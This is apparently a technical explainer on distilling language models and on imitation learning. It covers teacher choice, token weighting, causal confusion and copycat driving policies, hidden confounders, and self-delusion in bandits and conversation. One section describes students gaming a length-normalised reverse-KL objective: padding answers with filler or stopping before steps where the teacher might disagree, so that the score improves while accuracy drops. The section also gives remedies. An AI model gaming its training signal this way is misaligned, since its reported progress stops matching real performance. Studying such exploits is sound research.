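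A sign test gives p = 0.0078 for eight declines out of eight, but it assumes eight independent results. Several configurations shared one baseline, which scored from 40.0 to 46.7 percent on the same 30 AIME problems when Yang and colleagues tested it repeatedly. A lucky baseline score would make all of them look worse. Three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the method fails to help on such problems, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

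Developers can respond by changing the teacher. Song and Zheng describe two methods that train the teacher to continue text the student has begun. Prep-OPD does this once, before distillation starts, while SCOUT repeats it periodically as the student changes. Another method, TGOPD, checks whether the teacher can solve each problem and switches to reinforcement learning if it can't. Setting the threshold for this check too high also hurt results, because too few problems then had a teacher.

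Xie and colleagues instead change how much each position counts. With a student of 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion, training on only the first 30 percent of each response worked about as well as training on all of it. Training on the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing. Their fix multiplies the teacher's feedback at position t by

1 + γ(1 − share of the total teacher-student gap that has built up before t)

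with γ = 0.5. The first token gets a weight of 1.5. A token that comes after 60 percent of the gap has built up gets 1.2, and the weight approaches 1 at the end. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 42.4 to 49.3 percent after 10 training steps. By the end of training the gain had shrunk to 1.7 points, from 48.0 to 49.7, so the weighting speeds up learning more than it improves the final result.

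### Choosing a teacher

A better problem solver is not always a better teacher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers of different strength. To explain the results, they measured whether each teacher's token scores favored correct responses over wrong ones:

I = average of log(q/π) per token in the student's correct responses − the same average in its wrong ones

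The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning, had a negative I. Relative to the student, it gave higher probability to the student's wrong answers than to the student's correct ones. The student trained with this teacher stayed at about 2 percent on AIME 2025 in the training curves.

The paper's main results contradict part of this account. They give 13.5 percent on AIME 2025 for what appears to be the same pairing, almost the same as the 13.7 percent with a weaker teacher of 1.7 billion parameters. The stronger teacher still did not produce a better student than the weaker one. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the stronger teacher scored 65.4 and its student 28.1, while the weaker teacher scored 50.2 and its student 28.6. When the student was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through later training stages, the stronger teacher's student won on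 three of four competitions, although two of the margins were under a point.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the method does not expand what a student can do. With one attempt per problem, the trained students did far better than the original model. With up to 1,024 attempts, the original model nearly caught up, so they conclude that distillation mainly increases how often the model gives good answers it could already produce. That test is less convincing on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time.

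### Few useful tokens, and less variety

The shortcut of scoring only the token the student wrote measures how bad that token was but does not identify a better one. Suppose the student continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 0.9, "Melbourne" at 0.0999 and "Canberra" at 0.0001. Penalizing "Sydney" raises the scores of the other words in proportion to their current probabilities, so nearly all of the correction goes to "Melbourne". Song and Zheng describe a remedy called AOPD, which adds the teacher's top candidates at positions where the student's token scored badly.

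Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, also trace failures to the single-token shortcut. They find that the feedback is spread unevenly over the tokens, the teacher is unreliable on text the student generated, and the two models sometimes split text into different tokens or use different special markers. Their replacement for the shortcut performed 19.8 percent better than the standard version.

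Reverse KL makes a student's responses less varied, as the dinner example suggests, and Agarwal and colleagues saw this happen as they moved from forward to reverse KL. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, find that the reverse KL signal is also unstable where the teacher is uncertain and spreads its probability over many tokens. They add forward KL at those positions and use only reverse KL elsewhere. On six math benchmarks, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Eight attempts are a sensible test of variety because a student that always gives the same answer gains nothing from trying again.

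### Exploiting length

A student can reach a low reverse KL by producing useless text, because a teacher can assign high probability to such text. In 2023, Gu and colleagues saw students drift toward repeated phrases and empty answers. They responded by sampling from a mixture of the two models, with a weight of one fifth on the teacher, and by dividing the score for the remaining text by its length. Thinking Machines Lab later described reverse KL as "unhackable", on the grounds that a low value always means behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability.

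Dividing by length also lets the student raise its score without improving its answer. Suppose a wrong solution has 200 tokens with an average score log(q/π) of −0.5. If the student adds 1,800 tokens of filler on which it agrees with the teacher, the average rises to −0.05, almost eliminating the penalty. Wang and colleagues saw responses grow to the maximum permitted length in one experiment. In another, the student learned to restate the problem and stop before any step where the teacher might disagree. In both cases, agreement with the teacher improved while accuracy dropped.

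Wang and colleagues tried two remedies that limit extreme scores. One cuts off every token's score at fixed bounds. The other replaces a score s by sign(s) · log(1 + |s|), which turns −10 into −2.4 but barely changes −0.1. They say both eliminate the exploitation, but the effect on accuracy was smaller. With the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 28.6 with the cutoff and to 30.4 with the logarithm. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 26.7 to 28.1 with the cutoff and to 26.8 with the logarithm.

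### The same model as its own teacher

Finding a suitable teacher is easier if a copy of the student can serve as one. In *self-distillation*, the student answers a problem, and a copy of it reads the same problem together with extra information, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or an error message. The copy then scores the student's answer token by token, and training moves the student toward those scores. The copy is the same size as the student and has the same tendencies, so the mismatch that arises between strong teachers and weak students should be small. Song and Zheng list OPSD, SDFT and SDPO as methods of this kind.

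A student model can get useful help from a worked solution. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B the full solutions to 116 problems that it did not always solve, and its accuracy on them rose by 26.9 points. On the 57 problems it had never solved, it got only 17.5 percent right even with the solution, so it would usually be wrong as a teacher for those problems. In the same study, a training run with supervision from reference solutions and a larger teacher lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and on-policy distillation afterwards only returned the student to its starting accuracy. This was a single run, and results varied widely between runs in that study.

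Extra information also doesn't protect the copy from the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng describe a study of questions about images in which the copy saw a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. The more of the student's mistaken reasoning it read, the more it shifted from the right answer to the student's wrong one. The researchers strengthened the influence of what the copy saw by comparing its predictions when given the real image with its predictions when given a blank one. A copy that has read the solution may have the opposite problem. Like the driver with the radio, it can favor a step for a reason the student can't find in the problem.

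Results are better when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model and the aim is to restore a lost skill. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with general chat data. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79 percent. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83 percent, and the document score rose to 41 percent.

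When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company thinks this happened because a batch of samples never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so the first update changes the model slightly. The remaining samples then come from an older version of the model, which makes them off-policy. A fixed teacher that scores newly generated text keeps pulling the student back toward the same target.

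### Information from outside the two models

On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own text, but only with information the teacher has. If both models assign the same next-token probabilities throughout a false claim about a restaurant's menu, the loss on those tokens is zero, and training does not correct the claim. Sampling more student responses doesn't help, because neither model has access to the menu.

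Agarwal and colleagues got around this for summaries by combining distillation with reinforcement learning in which a separate model checked whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's. SDPO brings in outside information through the teacher, a copy of the student that also reads the result of running the student's program. The error message then affects the score of each token in the program, although the student never sees it while writing.

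In other cases the teacher gathered the information earlier. Thinking Machines Lab trained a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, during which the copy tried out solutions and received rewards for the ones that reached the right answer. The lab then used this copy to teach the original model, which reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had used.

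## Copying an expert's habits without the expert's reasons

Behavior cloning has no teacher to score the student's own output, so it can miss mistakes that never show up in recordings. A cloned policy can predict an expert's recorded actions almost perfectly by relying on the wrong features of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. It predicts the recordings well but drives badly, while the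 second drives well despite having less information.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a car that has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. Some networks received the previous action along with the usual observation, which in the Atari games meant a small number in the corner of the screen. Other networks got random noise in its place, or the plain screen. All of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the networks that saw the previous action either needed many more recordings to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted the expert better than the other networks but scored lower.

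The same paper reproduces results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. They trained two networks to drive, identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely (6.5 ± 5.7 against 3.4 ± 2.6), so that difference alone could be due to chance, but the network that predicted less well did better on all three driving measures.

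### Repeating the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues trace many such cases to one feature, the expert's previous action. They call this the *copycat problem*, which arises when the expert's successive actions are similar and the learner can infer the previous one from what it observes, for instance by comparing two camera frames.

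Suppose a recording shows a car that waits at a red light for 60 seconds and then drives for 40, with ten decisions a second. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, when the light turns green. A policy that looks at the light but misreads it 2 percent of the time is wrong about 20 times, so it looks worse on the recording. On the road, though, it sets off within a fraction of a second of the green light, while the first policy never sets off because it keeps repeating its own last action, which was to wait.

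A policy that only repeats the last action can score well on recorded driving, because the last action in its input is always the driver's. When the light changes, the driver releases the brake, and one step later the policy copies that action and is scored as correct. Teacher forcing hides a language model's errors in the same way. Held-out recordings don't reveal the fault, because the driver produced those too. It appears only when the policy drives and the last action is its own.

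Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies repeat their own past actions in six simulated robots. They removed velocities from the observations, so a policy needed two successive frames to tell how the robot was moving. They measured how well a robot's nine previous actions predicted its next one. On Hopper, the prediction error was eight times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert, so the clone repeated itself far more. A cloned walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move. Even so, the extra information helped on five of the six robots, where cloning from two frames earned more reward than cloning from one.

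*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar fault in simulated city driving, called the *inertia problem*. The network received a camera image, a navigation instruction and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle and often failed to start again after stopping. Codevilla and colleagues trained it on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of test drives that failed this way rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since extra hours mostly added more of the same common behaviors.

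The network needs the speed reading to learn when to speed up or slow down, so removing it isn't a solution. Codevilla and colleagues kept the reading and also trained the network to estimate the speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of drives that reached their goal in time without a collision rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

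### Finding the real causes

The recordings may not contain enough information to identify the expert's reasons. De Haan and colleagues used a standard statistical test on MountainCar to check whether an input gives any information about the expert's action beyond what the previous situation and action already give. Taken alone, each of the three inputs carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action. Given the previous situation and action, none carried more than 0.03 bits, because the car's position and speed follow exactly from their previous values and the last action. The test would therefore have ruled out all three inputs, including the two that the expert used.

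Their own method experiments on the candidate causes.

1. Describe each situation by n separate numbers. For the Atari games, a second network compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network on the recordings, each time blanking out a random subset of the inputs and telling the network which ones. The result is in effect a separate policy for every subset.
3. Let the policy for one subset act for a full run, and note the total reward.
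4. Estimate by linear regression how much each input adds to the reward, choose the next subset accordingly, and repeat.

With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets. The regression avoids trying them all by assuming that the inputs' effects add together. After tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the inputs the expert actually used. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched networks that had never seen the previous action. But it requires a score for each run, which imitation learning is supposed to do without.

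A variant collects expert labels for the situations where the policies disagree most. On MountainCar and Hopper, it scored higher than DAgger with the same small number of labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do comparably well. The variant didn't work on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor guide to the score there.

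In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify misleading inputs by varying the situation in which a run starts, without using rewards or expert labels. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never removes an input that the expert used, and they demonstrate the algorithm on two simple control tasks.

Wen and colleagues use only the recordings, but they know in advance that the previous action is the misleading feature. During training, a second network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and the policy learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. On Hopper, this method raised the reward from 293 to 683, although it made the prediction error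 on held-out recordings more than ten times larger. Adding noise to the internal representation raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,120 for DAgger after 1,000 expert labels and 1,780 for the expert. On the simulated humanoid, the best version earned 696, compared with 4,963 for the expert. With camera images as input, the improvement was not significant.

### More data, a simulator or the expert

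In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue against calling any of this a causal problem. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited, sufficiently varied data and a network able to represent that policy. Spencer and colleagues see the brake light example as drift, made worse by a feature that feeds the policy's own mistakes back to it.

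That fits both the earlier argument that a perfect copy doesn't drift and the networks that recovered once they had enough recordings. Spencer and colleagues also cloned experts on seven standard control tasks from 25 recordings each, and nearly every clone came within the expert's margin of error. On Hopper the clone earned 3,258 and the expert 3,554. More data made the stuck cars worse, but those recordings lacked the variety that the argument requires. The objection is right about unlimited data, but developers have to work with the recordings they can get, in which the informative moments are often rare.

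Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, some policy in the learner's class matches the expert, and the remedy is more data and a flexible enough network.

In the *Goldilocks* regime, no available policy matches the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner reaches. If the learner reaches none of them more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning loses at most

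min(HCμε, H²ε).

With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 50, this comes to 50. A simulator can reduce the loss without any new expert labels. The ALICE method runs the learner in simulation to see which situations it reaches, then gives more weight to the recorded examples from those situations.

In the traffic-light example, the recording has one frame in 1,000 where the light is green and the last action was braking. The copycat is in that situation for 400 frames in 1,000, which is 400 times as often, so the recorded frame gets a weight of 400. The copycat's weighted error on the recording is then 40 percent, the same as its error rate on the road. If the weights are accurate, the bound becomes Hμε, where ε is now the weighted error. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong in this regime. Their own tests can't show it, because cloning did so well on the standard tasks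 that ALICE had almost nothing to improve.

In the *hard* regime, the learner also reaches situations that the expert never visits. Reweighting the recordings can't supply examples of these situations, so the learner has to ask the expert what to do, as in DAgger.

### Experts who see more than the learner

None of these remedies is enough if the expert relied on something the learner can't observe. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a drone that films a highway from above, recording the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights that the drivers respond to. In a simplified version, the speed reading and the tail light are each 0 or 1, and the right action is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The expert sees both and always earns a reward of 1. The tail light is equally likely to be on or off whatever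 the speed reading, so a perfect clone chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5. More recordings don't help, and neither do expert labels, because the labels depend on a light the learner can't see.

Imitation is still possible when the hidden information doesn't matter for the result. If a driver chooses between two equally good lanes out of habit, a learner that picks each lane as often as the driver does will get the same results. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation can succeed if the learner observes a set of features such that, once these are fixed, whatever else influenced the expert's choice is related to the outcome only through that choice. If no such set exists, knowing which factors influence which is not enough to guarantee a successful copy. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends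 the condition to tasks with several decisions.

Using every available feature can break the condition. In another highway test, the learner could also see whether the car to the left was braking, which depended on the hidden tail light and on the weather. The weather also affected the outcome, but not the expert's speed. A clone that used the other car's braking as a clue to the tail light made its own speed depend on the weather. The distance between its results and the expert's was 0.29, against 0.002 for a clone that ignored the other car's braking. This extra input, unlike the brake light, does harm even with unlimited data.

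A learner can sometimes match the expert's average results even when the condition fails. Suppose the action affects the outcome through an intermediate result, and the recordings show that this result is good in 70 percent of the expert's runs. If the learner can calculate from the recordings that one action would make the result good 90 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, it can match the expert's 70 percent by choosing the first action 60 percent of the time. This can't work in the tail-light example, because each action alone scores 0.5, so no mixture of them can reach the expert's 1.

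Hidden information is easier to deal with when it stays the same throughout a task, because the learner may be able to infer it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested this with five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one and usually presses it. After each press, a signal indicates whether the button was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. Both the on-policy and the off-policy learner could use the whole history. After 2,000 presses, the on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked a button at random and kept pressing it whatever the signal, so it was right one time in five. A small change in how often the expert or the signal was wrong could switch it from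 one outcome to the other.

The theoretical guarantee for on-policy learners requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden factor and that early mistakes can be repaired. A learner that presses the wrong button can try again, but one that has to find out which bridge is closed may not get a second try. More recent theory covers hidden factors that change during a run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also allows for factors that neither the expert nor the learner can see, such as a gust of wind that moves both the car and the steering wheel. Both this paper and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same framework, treat the setting of Swamy and colleagues as a special case.

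The off-policy learner fails because it treats its own button presses as the expert's. Suppose the expert and the signal are each wrong 10 percent of the time. The expert presses the correct button with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.025, so after each press the learner raises its odds that the pressed button is correct by a factor of 36. If the button is in fact wrong, the signal lowers those odds by a factor of about 6 on average. If the expert is instead wrong half the time, each press raises the odds by a factor of only 4, which is less than the signal lowers them, so the learner can recover from a wrong choice.

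This error differs from the copycat problem, though the two look alike from the outside and Swamy and colleagues describe both as "latching". The copycat driver has learned the wrong cause, so its prediction is wrong when the light turns green, and more recordings of drivers setting off at green lights could correct it. Better prediction can't help the button learner, because it already calculates exactly how likely the expert would be to press each button after such a history. Its error, self-delusion, is to apply that calculation to presses the expert never made.

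## Self-delusion: taking one's own action as evidence

The same error can arise from a single choice. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle they call prize-or-frog, which is small enough to work out by hand.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what is inside it. An expert knows θ and always opens the box with the prize, so recordings of the expert contain only two kinds of run, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", in equal numbers. The recordings show a and o but not θ.

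A model that learns from these recordings predicts well when it only watches the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, only θ = 1 is consistent with that action, so the model predicts a prize and is always right.

Now let the model open a box itself. It can't observe θ, so it follows its own prediction of the expert and picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. Its input now reads "box 1", exactly as when the expert had opened that box, so the calculation is the same:

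P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done so after picking box 2 as well, but half the time it finds a frog. Its mistake is this certainty rather than the random pick, since no one can do better than picking at random without knowing θ.

### Conditioning and intervening

The certainty comes from the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert opens box a when the prize is in box θ. That factor is correct when the expert opened the box. A random pick is equally likely to be box 1 wherever the prize is, so it carries no information about θ.

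*Conditioning* on an action means including this factor. *Intervening*, written do(a) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means treating the action as set from outside, which removes the factor. After the box is open, the two updates are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Both updates keep the last factor, because the action still matters for interpreting the result. A frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2, whoever opened the box. Before the result is known, though, intervening leaves the probability of θ where it was, and the prediction becomes

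P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The idea predates large language models. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) introduces it with a statistician who fits a model to one data point, x₁, and then draws a simulated point, x₂, from the model. She wouldn't add x₂ to her data, because it only reflects what the model already contained. Then she learns that the source of the data will receive x₂ and produce x₃ in response. Because x₃ now depends on x₂, she should use x₂ to interpret x₃, but she still shouldn't count x₂ itself as data. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) gives a shorter version of the argument.

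Ordinary probability gives the same answer as causal notation if the model keeps track of who chose each action. When the model chose, the probability of the choice is the same for every θ and cancels out. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes the error as mixing up data that originated inside the model with data from outside it. Brains may also keep track of this difference. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that people can't tickle themselves because the motor system sends the senses a copy of each command.

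Dropping the factor is correct only if the choice was independent of θ given everything the model has observed. This is true of a program that picks with a random number generator. Ortega and Braun go further and call inference from one's own actions logically inconsistent, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, someone has already filled boxes according to a forecast of the player's choice, and philosophers still disagree about whether the player should treat the choice as evidence of what the boxes contain. That dispute doesn't apply to prize-or-frog, because nobody has forecast the model's guess.

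### Five arms

With only one choice to make, the delusion makes a prediction wrong but doesn't change the model's chance of a prize. It starts to reduce the model's winnings when there are more choices to come. Ortega and colleagues show this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot-machine levers ("arms") that pay out at different rates. One of five arms, each equally likely to be the best, pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows the best arm, θ, but pulls it with probability only 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

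Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. If arm 3 is best, the expert would pull it with probability 0.6 and it would fail with probability 0.25. If another arm is best, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.75. The probability that arm 3 is best becomes

conditioning: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33

intervening: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08

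| | Arm 3 is best | Each other arm is best | Model pulls arm 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the failure, conditioning | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| After the failure, intervening | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

When the model conditions on its own pull of an arm, it becomes more confident in that arm even if the pull fails, though a failure should count against the arm. The pull itself multiplies the arm's odds relative to any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the failure only divides them by 3. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds, and a successful one multiplies them by 18.

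Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 pulls for each kind of update. In all of them, arm 1 is best.

| Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|
| 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

All three runs settle on arm 1 with intervening, but only the second does with conditioning. In the first run, arm 3 gave a reward on 5 of its 19 pulls, about the rate expected of a bad arm. Conditioning on those pulls favors arm 3 over an arm the model never tried by about 31 billion to one, whereas intervening favors the untried arm by about 20,000 to one. In the third run, the model tried arm 1 on the tenth pull and got a reward, but then went back to arm 2 for nine pulls. At that point, conditioning put the probability that arm 2 was best at 98 percent, and intervening would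 have put it at 5 percent.

The printed runs don't quite fit the stated probabilities. A model that copies this expert should pull some other arm 40 percent of the time even when it is certain which arm is best, so 18 pulls of arm 3 in a row would happen at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The simulation may have always pulled the arm rated most likely to be best. The conclusion still holds, because an arm wrongly rated best would get most of the pulls under the stated probabilities too. That arm's weight in the calculation would roughly double with each step, while the weight of the truly best arm would grow by about a quarter.

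### Thompson sampling

Intervening corrects the probabilities for θ, but the model also needs a rule for choosing its next action. Ortega and colleagues use

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) = Σ_θ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, past) · P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ).

This is the average of what the expert would do for each possible θ, weighted by how probable that θ now is. The model can sample an action from it without calculating the sum by drawing one value of θ from the current probabilities and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. Statisticians call this *Thompson sampling*, and they used it long before anyone connected it to imitation. After the failed pull, the model would draw arm 3 as the best arm 8 percent of the time and each of the others 23 percent of the time. It tries different arms because the draws differ, and it settles on one as the results make one value of θ much more probable than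 the rest.

Ortega and Braun derived this rule by asking which single agent best imitates, on average, the expert for whichever world it is in, as measured by KL divergence. The answer is ordinary Bayesian prediction if the agent only watches, but if it acts and treats its own past actions as interventions, the unique answer is the formula above, which they named the *Bayesian control rule*.

They prove that the agent's behavior converges to that of the right expert if there are finitely many candidate worlds and two conditions hold. First, chance must not cause unlimited swings in the evidence for and against each candidate. Second, if two worlds look the same to someone following the right expert, the same behavior must be right in both, since otherwise the agent might never find out which one it is in.

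In a test with ten levers, the rule eventually matched Gittins indices, a method that calculates in advance how much each lever is worth trying. The Gittins method did better early on, but its calculations took several hours. A simpler strategy, which usually pulls the lever that looks best and occasionally a random one, got stuck and pulled the best lever only about 60 percent of the time.

The rule can also be very slow. Ortega and Braun describe two possible worlds, one where the only reward comes after k presses of button A in a row, and one where it comes after k presses of button B in a row. A good planner would press A k times and know which world it was in. The control rule draws a new θ before every press, so it mixes A and B at random until it happens to produce the right sequence, which takes on the order of 2ᵏ presses, or more than a million for k = 20. It never presses a button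 to find out which world it is in, because each press copies an expert who already knows.

### The menu again

Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to conversation. Suppose a person writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the person writes x₃, and the model has to continue with x₄. Here θ stands for whatever the human writers in the training data knew but did not write down. A model trained on human text continues as if a person had also written x₂:

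P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

For a word that the model chose itself, the correct version is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

Training fits the model's next-word probabilities directly, and the model never performs either calculation explicitly. For text that people wrote, the best fit matches the first formula.

In the fast-food conversation, x₁ is the question about the menu, x₂ is "cheeseburgers", and x₃ is the customer's objection that the restaurant serves tacos. Suppose that 60 percent of such restaurants serve cheeseburgers and the rest serve tacos, that staff describe their own menu correctly 95 percent of the time, and that the customer is ten times as likely to object if the menu is tacos. Conditioning on x₂ counts the model's own guess as evidence about the menu, which outweighs the customer's objection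 and gives odds of 1.5 × 19 / 10 = 2.85 for cheeseburgers, or a probability of 74 percent. Intervening on x₂ leaves the guess out of the evidence and gives odds of 1.5 / 10 = 0.15, or 13 percent.

The invented conversation is harder to explain fully. After the customer objects, the assistant replies that tacos are on the menu. If this were treated as a staff member's statement, it would be evidence for tacos and cancel the earlier reply. The return to cheeseburgers follows only if the new reply is weak evidence, perhaps because people often repeat a correction just to be polite.

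Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of its input. People who name a paper's author have usually checked, so the model may go on to defend the name.

A model could learn to treat its own words differently from other people's, but it would have to learn how to treat both. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word x and its intervened version do(x) as separate symbols. With two possible words at each of three positions, there are 8 possible histories, or 64 if each word can also be the model's own. A label on each word would show the model who wrote it, but the model also needs training data in which its own words really were guesses. If large amounts of its unmarked output are added to the training text,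 the next model learns from those guesses as if people had written them, which reinforces the original errors.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the correct probabilities without explicitly calculating with θ. It needs an expert present during training.

1. Draw a value of θ, such as the best arm, and show it to the expert but not to the model.
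2. The model gives a probability for each possible action and draws its own action from them.
3. The expert reveals which action it would have taken. The penalty on the model is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
4. Discard the expert's action and carry out the model's.
5. The model predicts the result, sees what actually happens, and receives a penalty of the same kind for its prediction.
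6. Repeat from step 2 until the run ends.

They call step 3 *counterfactual teaching*, because the penalty concerns an action that nobody carried out. Step 5 is *factual teaching*.

The method works because the model draws its actions without access to θ, so the actions in the training data can't be evidence about θ. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first in 2,000 training runs. Arm 3 is best in 400 of them, and 100 of those pulls fail. Of the other 1,600 pulls, 1,200 fail. That leaves 1,300 runs with the history "arm 3, nothing". The expert then names arm 3 as the next pull in 60 of the 100 runs where it is best and 120 of the 1,200 where it isn't, which is 14 percent overall.

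Now take 2,000 recordings in which the expert pulled arm 3 first. Arm 3 is best in 1,200 of them, and 300 of those pulls fail. Of the other 800 pulls, 600 fail. After a failure, the expert pulls arm 3 again in 180 of the 300 recordings and 60 of the 600, or 27 percent overall. These are the two figures in the table for the failed pull. Counterfactual teaching produces the intervening figure, and behavior cloning produces the conditioning figure.

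The routine resembles DAgger. Swamy and colleagues point out that, with log loss, it is equivalent to FORWARD, an older relative of DAgger from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper. Unlike the drift that DAgger was designed to correct, self-delusion doesn't disappear as the copy improves. A perfect predictor of the expert's recorded pulls still repeats arm 3 after a failure 27 percent of the time instead of 14. A larger network or more recordings only bring the model closer to 27 percent. On several simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that policies trained only on recordings did worse with access to the run's history than without it. Learners that trained on their own runs could use the history to identify the hidden factor.

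DAgger with the whole history as input can therefore correct self-delusion as well as drift. However, its dataset keeps the expert's runs from the first round, where pulling arm 3 really was evidence that arm 3 was best. If these were mixed with the learner's runs without labels, the model would learn a figure between 14 and 27 percent. That figure approaches the right one as later rounds add more of the learner's runs.

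### Why recordings are not enough

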